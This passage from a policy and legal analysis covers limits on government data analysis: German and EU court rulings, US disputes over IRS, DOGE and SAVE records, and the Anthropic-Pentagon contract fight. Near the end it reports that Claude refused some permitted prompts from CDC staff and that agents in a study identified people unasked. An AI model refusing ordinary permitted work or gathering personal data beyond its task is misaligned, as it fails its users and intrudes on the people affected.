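How strong the justification must be depends on how much data the software may use and what it may do with it.

| Reach of the analysis | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Serious intrusion, from broad data or powerful methods | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life or the security of the state |
| Less serious intrusion, because the law restricts data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a particularly weighty interest with a lower threshold of danger |
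| No deeper insight than police could realistically gain by hand, only faster | Purpose limitation alone may be enough |

An "identifiable danger" requires specific facts, not general experience. The facts must show at least what kind of incident may happen, that it may happen within a foreseeable time, and that particular people are likely to be involved.

Under the judgment, an analysis is more intrusive if it uses an open search, which looks for patterns without starting from a search term tied to known facts. It is also more intrusive if the search is aimed at no particular person or if the results evaluate people instead of just showing matches. The court suggested making analysis less intrusive by capping the number of matching steps the software may take before a person has to intervene. It had ordinary programmed steps in mind, but the same cap would suit an AI agent.

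Under US rules, the question "Who is organizing Saturday's protest?" avoids the extra protections for Americans because it names nobody, but on the German court's criteria, that is one reason to regard the search as more intrusive. If a police analyst put this question to a model with access to a large store of records, the law authorizing the search would probably have to require an identifiable danger to life or to something equally important. An ordinary protest poses no such danger, so the analyst could not run the search, whatever purpose they claimed.

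Requiring facts that indicate a danger avoids much of the difficulty of proving a motive, because a reviewer can check those facts without knowing what the analyst wanted. But the rule would also block many proper questions, such as whether a foreign government is paying for a protest, because the analyst would usually have no danger to point to. And if there were specific signs of planned violence, an analyst with an improper motive could use them to justify the search.

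The court judged the two laws by what they allowed, not by how the police used them. The states had argued that the technology for unlimited analysis did not exist. The court replied that any method a law permits counts, even if it only becomes possible later. This rule is sensible for general-purpose models because a software update can change their abilities while the law that authorizes them stays the same.

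### Self-learning systems

The Bundesverfassungsgericht was particularly concerned that self-learning systems, which it equated with artificial intelligence, could refine police profiles of suspicious behavior, or create new ones, in ways that nobody could check. It also warned of discrimination, and of private companies or foreign states manipulating the software or accessing the data unnoticed. Police may therefore use such systems only with special procedural safeguards. A law that lets police analyze data before there is an identifiable danger must explicitly prohibit self-learning systems.

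The court did not specify the safeguards. It is also unclear whether "self-learning" covers a language model whose weights stay fixed while the police use it. The court's reasons still seem to apply to such a model, because it can draw new conclusions about a person and officials may be unable to trace how it reached them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, had set a narrower limit eight months earlier. The case concerned an EU directive that requires airlines to hand over passenger records, which authorities compare with police databases and with criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, had challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), authorities may not use self-learning systems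 that can change the screening criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

Taken literally, this would not exclude a language model with fixed weights. But the criteria must also be set in advance, and passengers must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to go to court. An instruction such as "flag anyone who looks suspicious" would meet neither requirement, because the real criteria would be somewhere in the model's weights. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, points out that the court also objected to the opacity of AI. A model could more plausibly help an official draft criteria, if the official fixed them before screening began.

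The court also set other limits on the same data. A person must check every automated match, because the system produced a substantial number of false matches in 2018 and 2019. Authorities may use the records only against terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel, so a country may not use them to improve border controls or combat illegal immigration. After six months, they may keep a passenger's records only with objective evidence of a risk, which rules out keeping everyone's for five years. Later searches generally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority, on a reasoned request. Because these rules separately limit the data, the method and the later use, the others still apply if one fails.

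### What Germany has done since the judgment

The German ruling led to more police data analysis. The court had specified the conditions under which such analysis would be lawful, and legislatures took this as encouragement to authorize it. In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) describes a wave of state and federal legislation and notes that constitutional complaints are already pending against two of the new laws.

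Bavaria's interior minister announced on the day of the judgment that the state would write a legal basis for its own analysis system, VeRA (Euro Security, *Herrmann*, 2023). The civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) filed a complaint against the resulting power in July 2025. Hesse rewrote its law, and the new version is now before the same court. In their statement to the court, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) discussed the law's openness to any method, its vague wording, and whether anyone can audit the system.

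Other states have followed. In October 2025, a parliamentary committee in Baden-Württemberg backed a bill to introduce automated analysis, according to the Landtag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses des Inneren, für Digitalisierung und Kommunen* (2025). Experts rejected a similar bill in Saxony-Anhalt, according to *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*, an overview by the news site netzpolitik.org.

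Germany's Bundestag first debated new digital powers for police and prosecutors on July 8, 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026). The bills would allow the Federal Criminal Police Office and the federal police to use automated analysis. Baack (2026) reported in *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* that more than 167,000 people had signed a petition against the package by July 9.

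Legal scholars and advocates have criticized the bills. Brüning (2026) objects in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* that the planned changes to the code of criminal procedure set low thresholds and do not require a judge's approval. Rohrbach (2026) argues in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the bills do nothing to stop officers who are looking for one piece of information from searching far more data than they need. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of the limits the court offered them, especially the choice of which databases to include.

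The most far-reaching criticism concerns the merging of data before any analysis. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that combining the records of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders in one permanent pool is already a serious intrusion, and that the laws are unconstitutional because they set neither time limits nor thresholds for storing data there. The US surveillance court took nearly the opposite view in 2023, treating indexing and labeling as harmless until somebody retrieves the data. Botta's view is also stricter than the 2023 German judgment, which dealt mainly with the conditions for running an analysis. The German court's rulings on the pending complaints may show how much of Botta's argument it accepts.

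The judgment concerned police powers and does not directly bind the intelligence services. Germany's data protection authorities nevertheless called on both the police and the intelligence services to heed it in *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2023). A think tank, interface, found that the services had been expanding their automated analysis for more than ten years without specific rules, and argued that this fell short of the constitutional minimum. On November 13, 2026, the Bundestag passed a broad reform of intelligence law, which Hausding's *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (2026) describes as controversial. The government said it aimed to overhaul and strengthen the capabilities of the foreign and domestic services.

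### Copies that outlive their rules

Deletion rules can fail when an agency copies data into a system that does not apply them. Two European cases show that this can last a long time and that a regulator or court may be able to do little about it.

Europol, the EU's police agency, receives large datasets from national police forces. Its rules allowed it to process data only on certain groups, such as suspects, their contacts, victims and witnesses, so it had to sort each dataset to find out whom it covered. Much of the data stayed unsorted. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, reprimanded Europol in 2020. In January 2022 the Supervisor gave Europol six months to sort each new dataset and ordered it to delete any data still unsorted after that. Europol had a year to comply for data it already held.

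The order was soon overtaken by an amended Europol regulation, which came into force in June 2022. It gave the agency 18 months, extendable to three years, to sort new data, and let it keep processing much of the old data under transitional rules. The supervisor asked the EU's General Court to annul those transitional rules. In September 2023 the court dismissed the case as inadmissible, without deciding whether the rules were lawful.

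The law limited whose data Europol could hold, but applying that limit required sorting the data, which nobody finished doing. Legislators then changed the limit to fit the data Europol already held. A language model could sort the data much faster, which would remove one excuse for delay, but it would have to read everything, including the records of people whose data Europol should never have kept.

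In January 2023 the UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, ruled on a case about MI5, the domestic intelligence service, brought by the campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International. It found that MI5 had unlawfully held intercepted data from late 2014 to April 2019 because the systems storing it lacked proper safeguards for review and deletion. MI5 had also been slow to tell ministers and overseers, although ministers approve surveillance warrants partly on the assurance that these safeguards work. The tribunal criticized the Home Office for not asking enough questions after it was warned.

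The tribunal declared the conduct unlawful but left the warrants in place because it judged that quashing them would have been very damaging to national security. The ruling is strong evidence that an agency can have lawful deletion rules and still lose control of its copies of data for years. It is weaker evidence of misuse, since holding data too long does not show that anyone read it for an improper reason.

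A system built around a language model creates more copies of personal data for an agency to track. A single intercepted message may exist as the original, an embedding, a passage in a log, a line in an agent's notes and a sentence in a saved summary. An agency that deletes the original on time must also find all the others. In Hesse, the platform regularly synchronized its copies with the source databases, which also removed records that had been deleted there. The same method would work for embeddings that stay linked to their source records, but not for a summary that combines fifty messages, unless the software recorded which messages went into it.

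### Purpose limits for trained models

Synchronization cannot change what a model has learned in training. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, proposes attaching the purpose limit to the model itself. Their example is a university hospital that trains a model to detect depression and anxiety from voice recordings of patients, who agreed to this for medical research. The hospital then sells the model to an insurance company, which uses it to analyze the voices of people who call to apply for a policy.

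When an insurer buys a model trained on hospital patients' data, data protection law does little to stop the sale if the training has made the patients anonymous, because the law covers only personal data. The law does apply when the insurer analyzes an applicant's voice, but the applicant may have to consent to get insurance. The applicants are most at risk, and a rule that protects only the patients does not help them because they never gave the hospital any data.

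Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier define purpose limitation for AI models in two ways. Under the first definition, an organization may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. The second covers cases where an organization shares the anonymized data instead of the model, such as a hospital sharing anonymized recordings. Anyone who trains a model on such a dataset would have to prove why the data was originally collected, and train and use the model only in keeping with that purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would also require developers to register with a public authority any model that could serve high-risk secondary uses.

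The hospital's model has one obvious purpose, but a general-purpose model has none that a regulator could fix. Its training data comes from millions of sources, and under the first definition it could serve only the purposes they all share:

permitted(model) = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Here Pᵢ is the set of purposes for which someone collected source i. If one source is a medical forum and another a collection of product reviews, those two alone may have no purpose in common, in which case nobody could lawfully use the model. The developer could declare a purpose such as "general assistance", but this would permit almost any use. The registration duty would not help distinguish between general-purpose models either, since nearly all of them could serve some high-risk use.

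The proposal works better for a copy of a general-purpose model that an agency has fine-tuned on its own files. If a tax office trains a copy on tax returns, the rule could forbid the office to pass that copy to the police, even if no return can be recovered from the weights. The original model would remain unrestricted, but it would contain nothing from the returns. The rule adds little for a model that only retrieves records, because the records are not training data. The purpose limit then has to apply to the stored records and to each use of the system. In *A New Operating System of the State*, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) extend their concern to such systems and argue that private platforms can gradually erode purpose limitation when governments come to depend on them.

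### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also regulates AI partly by purpose. Uses it classes as "high-risk" carry the strictest duties short of a ban, including keeping logs and having people oversee the system. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police analysis tools usually fall into this group. For some general-purpose systems, an organization that changes the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties. A police force that turned an office assistant into a tool for assessing suspects could take on those duties.

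None of this applies to systems placed on the market, put into service or used solely for military, defense or national security purposes. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes them, whether a public agency or a private company does the work. The exclusion depends on how a system is used rather than who runs it, so an intelligence service's payroll software is not automatically exempt.

If a company sells one analysis system to both a police force and an intelligence service, the EU AI Act covers the system and the company has to comply. The intelligence service may still use the system for national security without following the Act's rules for users. If it later lends the system to the police for an ordinary criminal investigation, the Act applies to that use. Someone therefore has to record the purpose of each use, but the Act gives no outside regulator the power to check that record within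 an intelligence service.

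## Civil agencies: shared and purchased records

Statutes such as the Privacy Act limit how American civil agencies search and share their records. No outside court approves these practices in advance, as the FISC does for Section 702 data, and people usually have to sue to find out whether an agency has followed the law. Lawsuits since 2025 over tax, Social Security and personnel records have produced detailed evidence of what happens to purpose limits when an agency's own leaders want to use records for a new purpose. Purchased data raises a different problem because it comes with few purpose limits.

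### Tax addresses for immigration enforcement

Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax information confidential unless an exception applies. One exception covers nontax criminal investigations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the requesting agency must ask in writing and supply the taxpayer's name and address. The information may go only to employees who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or a resulting case, and they may use it only for that work. This purpose limit is much more precise than the Privacy Act's compatibility test.

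In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed on procedures for sharing addresses under this exception. The agreement covers only the enforcement of criminal immigration laws, not deportation, which is a civil process. ICE then sent the IRS a file on about 1.28 million people and asked for their last known addresses. The IRS returned 47,289, or 3.7 percent.

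For 42,695 of these, IRS software matched the person's name and taxpayer number and released the address without checking the one ICE had supplied. ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that looked like a ZIP code. Some entries had no street name, and some read "Unknown Address".

The IRS admitted in February 2026 that it had released addresses in response to incomplete requests, but estimated that these made up less than 5 percent of the total, or fewer than about 2,400. A federal judge counted far more, finding that the IRS had broken the law in every case matched by taxpayer number, according to Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026). The counts differ because the IRS counted only requests that were visibly deficient, while the judge counted every release made without first checking that the request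 contained an address.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the government also told the court that one ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. It argued that some investigations begin with a broad look at an agency's records, and that an employee who does this work is involved personally and directly enough to qualify. Under that reading, the limit on recipients would restrict very little, since any analyst with a large dataset could claim to be investigating everyone in it. The judge rejected the argument and held that the exception does not cover someone who merely passes the information on.

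Three lawsuits have challenged different parts of the arrangement:

| Lawsuit | What it challenges | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* | The agreement as written | D.C. Circuit declined to block it, February 24, 2026 |
| *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS* | The procedure the IRS actually used | D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking it, September 8, 2026 |
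| *Community Economic Development Center v. Bessent* | ICE's use of the addresses, among other things | District court barred the use on February 5, 2026; appeal argued October 7 |

The D.C. Circuit's two rulings are consistent. In the first, the court held that the law probably allows the IRS to give out an address alone if the request meets every condition. The agreement repeated those conditions, but the software left some out. In the second, the court held that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the tax code. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the judges objected to the procedure's automated review of huge numbers of records without individual checks. They also warned officials that willful disclosure can bring civil and criminal penalties.

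The Massachusetts order matters because it bars ICE and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), from viewing, copying or acting on addresses that ICE already has. Blocking further releases does not restrict the use of those addresses. The government argues that the sharing is lawful and that the organizations suing have suffered no real injury, according to Thomson Reuters' *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The appeals judges seemed unconvinced at the October hearing and repeatedly suggested that the government's reading could let it target nearly anyone's private returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

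For this, the IRS used ordinary software that compared names and numbers, according to a declaration by its chief risk and control officer. It did not use a general-purpose model, so the case shows how a purpose limit fares when the agency's leaders want the new use, not how a language model affects one. A few lines of code could have rejected every request without a street address. Checking by hand whether each of the 1.28 million requests came from someone working on the named person's case would have occupied about 100 full-time employees for a year, at ten minutes per request. A model could do some of that checking, but ICE could just as easily use one to write 1.28 million plausible statements of purpose.

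### DOGE and Social Security records

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on January 20, 2025, to make government technology more efficient. Its staff soon sought access to Social Security Administration (SSA) records, which include bank account numbers, medical histories and citizenship status. Career officials resisted, and some resigned. A new acting head of the agency then granted access.

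Three organizations representing seven million people sued. They argued that the access itself was unlawful, because the Privacy Act lets an agency's employees see records only if they need them for their duties. They did not at first claim that DOGE had misused the data. The government replied that the agency's DOGE team needed the records to find fraud and modernize technology. A purpose that broad could justify opening almost any record the agency holds.

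A district judge restricted DOGE's access on March 20, 2025, and issued a longer-lasting injunction in April. On June 6 the Supreme Court suspended the injunction, so the team could use the records while the appeals continued.

The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction in April 2026 but rejected the idea that access within the government is harmless. Judge Heytens (2026), in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*, compared DOGE to a janitor who reads a psychiatric patient's private journal because the psychiatrist handed it over. The patient is harmed even though the janitor and the psychiatrist work in the same office. Nine of the 15 judges agreed that the organizations could probably show enough injury to sue.

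A different group of nine judges voted to vacate the injunction. Heytens and two colleagues reasoned that other remedies might be available at the end of the case, including damages or an order to destroy any illegally obtained data. The other six relied mainly on the Supreme Court's order. The destruction remedy depended on the data having stayed with a small group inside the government, as the record before the district court indicated.

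By then the government had admitted that parts of that record were wrong. In a January 2026 filing, which the plaintiffs' lawyer Swift (2026), in *AFSCME v. SSA*, forwarded to the appeals court, the agency described several events it had only recently discovered:

| Event in 2025 | What the agency could establish |
|---|---|
| Searches of Social Security number records after the March 20 court order | The last was at about 9:30 a.m. on March 24 |
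| Access to personal data granted on March 26 and revoked on April 2 | The employee never used it |
| Access through a call center profile, April 9 to June 11 | Unknown whether the employee viewed personal data |
| Encrypted file emailed to DHS on March 3, with a senior DOGE adviser copied in | Probably names and addresses of about 1,000 people; the agency cannot open it |
| Data shared through Cloudflare, an unapproved outside service, March 7 to 17 | Unknown what the team shared or whether it is still there |

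The agency could reconstruct activity in its data warehouse almost to the minute. Once data left by email or through an outside service, the agency could establish very little, so a court would have trouble ordering anyone to destroy the copies. The logs also didn't lead to prompt discovery. The agency's review drew on records it obtained in October 2025 or later, more than six months after the searches.

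A political group asked two members of the DOGE team at the Social Security Administration to analyze voter rolls, a task unrelated to fraud in Social Security programs. The group's stated aim was to find voter fraud and overturn election results in certain states. One of the two members signed a "Voter Data Agreement" as an agency employee without going through the agency's approval process. The agency found no evidence that it had shared data with the group. It referred two matters to the office that enforces limits on federal employees' political activity.

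Two further allegations are more serious but less certain. In *Peters Letter to SSA Commissioner*, Senator Peters cites an internal assessment of a DOGE project that moved sensitive data to a cloud system without verified security controls. The assessment put the chance of a breach with catastrophic effects at between 35 and 65 percent. A whistleblower has claimed that a former DOGE member took Social Security data to a new job, but a Fourth Circuit judge stressed that this claim was unsubstantiated.

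The district judge allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence about these events. The government argued that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team, but in June Judge Hollander (2026) refused to withdraw the order in *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*.

In October 2026 a court in New York went further on similar facts. It ruled that the Office of Personnel Management, which holds records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants, had broken the Privacy Act by giving DOGE access. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026) quotes Judge Denise Cote's finding that nothing in the record showed a "modernization agenda" had prompted the access. Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which helped bring the case. This is the clearest ruling in these cases that a stated purpose did not match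 the facts, but it came 21 months after the access began. The court has not yet decided on a remedy, and the plaintiffs still want it to order deletion of any copies that DOGE staff have, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

The Social Security Administration's January filing describes searches, emails and shared files, but doesn't mention a language model. The Washington Post did report in February 2025, citing unnamed people familiar with the work, that DOGE staff had fed sensitive Education Department data into AI software to look for spending cuts. The evidence on the Social Security records again concerns what happens when an agency's leaders favor a new use for them.

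### From benefits records to voter checks

The government has also given Social Security records a new official purpose. Since 1986, agencies have used a DHS program called SAVE to check the immigration status of noncitizens who apply for public benefits. In 2025 the administration connected SAVE to Social Security records so that states could check whether voters are citizens.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) describes how states use SAVE to check voters' citizenship. A state uploads a person's name, date of birth or Social Security number, and can submit many people at once. SAVE sends these details to the Social Security Administration, which searches its files and sends DHS the person's full Social Security number and citizenship status. The state then receives either confirmation of citizenship or a request for more information.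 If the system still cannot confirm citizenship, the state must ask the voter for proof. These are automated database matches, and the court does not describe any use of a language model.

In June 2026 a district court ruled in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* that the changes violated the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act. Judge Sooknanan (2026) described the result as a centralized database of the kind Congress had tried to prevent decades earlier. On the merits, the government mainly argued that another statute lets DHS use the records regardless of any other law. On September 25 the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions for now, so states could use the system before the November elections (PBS News, *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database*, 2026). In both this case and the Social Security case, the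 disputed use went ahead before the courts had finally decided whether it was lawful.

### Data that the government buys

Agencies can also buy information about Americans from data brokers, companies that collect and resell records such as phone locations and browsing histories. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies have argued that the ruling does not apply when they buy similar data on the open market.

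The Privacy Act does little to fill the gap. Its compatibility test depends on why an agency collected a record, so it probably doesn't matter that a phone's owner shared the location with an app to get a weather forecast. If staff search the data on the broker's system, the agency may not hold a record that the Act covers.

Official documents confirm such purchases. In a report declassified in 2023, an advisory group to the Director of National Intelligence concluded that purchased data covers nearly everyone and includes information that agencies could once have obtained only through targeted collection, if at all. The NSA confirmed in a letter released in January 2024 that it buys records of internet traffic, including some for purely domestic connections. These records show which computers communicated but not the contents of the messages.

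The Brennan Center argues that buying data lets agencies avoid the warrant requirement, and that AI makes this more dangerous because software can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life. In the protest case, purchased location data might show which phones were at the church before the bus left and where those phones spent the night. A model could then connect those addresses with names and social media posts without anyone searching intercepted messages. Experiments on linking anonymous accounts to real people support the general point, but did not test purchased location data.

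The government replies that the data is for sale to anyone. A senior Pentagon official wrote in a letter released in 2024 that no law or ruling known to the department required a court order for information equally available to foreign adversaries, companies and private citizens. This argument supports the purchase, since it would be odd if a foreign intelligence service could buy a dataset that the Pentagon could not, but it does little to settle what the government may do with the data afterward. A private buyer cannot combine the data with tax returns or intercepted messages, or arrest anyone because of what it shows.

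Agencies can set their own purpose limits on purchased data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it kept location data from phones in the United States in a separate database, which staff could search only with special approval. It had granted that approval five times in two and a half years. By contrast, the DHS inspector general found in 2023 that three DHS agencies had used phone location data without following the department's privacy rules, and that one employee had used it to track coworkers. The Defense Intelligence Agency's approach suggests that a purpose limit can work on purchased data, but an agency can drop a limit it adopted voluntarily.

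It is unclear whether any agency has run a general-purpose model on purchased data. The disclosures from 2021 to 2024 concern purchases and ordinary searches. The language models that the Pentagon is deploying on classified networks might be able to access such data, but this has not been publicly confirmed. The Brennan Center's warning about this capability is well founded, but no use of it has been documented yet.

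### What federal AI guidance requires

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which set rules for AI use across civil agencies. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, ongoing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

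An agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's intended purpose, whether the data suits it, and the possible effects on privacy and civil liberties. The assessment is useful because it commits the agency to a purpose in writing, but that is the AI system's purpose, not the one for which people supplied their data. A tool for finding people who owe the government money could have a clear purpose and accurate data even if the data came from medical claims. The Privacy Act would still apply, as would the exceptions that the administration relied on in the DOGE cases.

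The memorandum would have done little in those cases anyway. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover the matching program the IRS used. It also excludes AI in national security systems. A general-purpose assistant for office staff may fall outside the strictest requirements too, if the agency can argue that employees make the decisions and the assistant only helps them find records. OMB told agencies to write policies on acceptable uses of generative AI, but left each agency to decide how closely to tie a model's access to a purpose. A later memorandum, M-26-04 (December 2025), covers the truthfulness and political neutrality of language models that agencies buy.

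Other White House policy favors wider access. An executive order of March 20, 2025, on "information silos" directed agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records, as far as the law allows, and to remove barriers to sharing between agencies. Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can also waive the minimum practices for a particular system, even though the officer works for the same leaders who may want the new use. The officer must first give written reasons and must report the waiver to OMB.

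## Vendors' use restrictions in government contracts

Federal officials can waive many of the limits in their own AI guidance, but not those set by the company that supplies the model. A vendor can write a limit into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or run the service itself and block uses it objects to. In 2026 a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested contractual limits. Two lawsuits made much of the negotiation public.

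### The contracts and the two restrictions

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It also describes an August agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, to offer a government version of Claude to all three branches.

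The Pentagon's version had a looser usage policy than the commercial one. By January 2026 the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In fall 2025, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording.

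Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. The concern about unintended collection has some experimental support, since agents in one study sometimes identified people without being asked.

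The Pentagon's best argument was about reliability during operations. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but a commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a phone call to a supplier. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

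### The measures against Anthropic

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

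The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal in early March, under two laws.

These measures did far more than cancel a contract. Anthropic estimated that they would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. Yet on March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft, saying the two sides were "very close".

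### Two courts, two conclusions

Anthropic challenged one designation and the wider bans in California, and the other designation in the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled them unlawful on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also held that the law behind the designation is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

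Much of the government's technical case failed in Lin's court. Michael had warned in a four-page risk memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin found no articulable basis for expecting this, and noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

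The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, citing an active military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3 (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

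The majority's free speech reasoning, reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relies on the order of events. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a large contract even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article in January 2026 calling for safeguards, and acted only after the company refused the contract term. The majority therefore concluded that the refusal, not the criticism, caused the designation. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not reach this question because she thought the statute did not authorize the designation.

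The majority also accepted that restrictions could be dangerous in themselves. It wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model, but this does not fully answer the concern, because a model can refuse a request without a signal from the company. This happened on a small scale in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

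The timing fits both courts' accounts of the motive, because the contract refusal and the public criticism came together. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is plausible for a decision to keep Claude out of military systems, but much less plausible for an order that would stop a company making army boots from using Claude in its accounts department. Lin reviewed that order among other measures, and the government conceded to her that no statute authorized it.

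Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was still pending in late November.

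At the start of December, the Pentagon could therefore exclude Claude from the procurements covered by the law that the D.C. Circuit considered, but Lin's ruling against the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott remained in force. Neither case involved an alleged breach of the surveillance restriction, so no court has had to decide what that restriction means. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, however, a vendor that insists on such a limit risks being formally designated a security risk as well as losing the contract.

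### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's published account, the contract allows use for all lawful purposes but restricts surveillance and autonomous weapons. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with existing legal authorities. Critics pointed out that this seemed to add little to the law.

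On March 2 OpenAI published amended contract wording that says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. Another sentence applies this restriction to deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data that the government buys. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a further change to the contract.

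OpenAI described several safeguards behind these words:

- The model runs only in the cloud, not on equipment such as drones.
- OpenAI keeps control of its own safety software, including classifiers that look for prohibited uses.
- OpenAI employees with security clearances stay involved in the work.
- The contract refers to surveillance laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed, so a later, looser policy should not widen the permitted uses.
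- OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks its terms.

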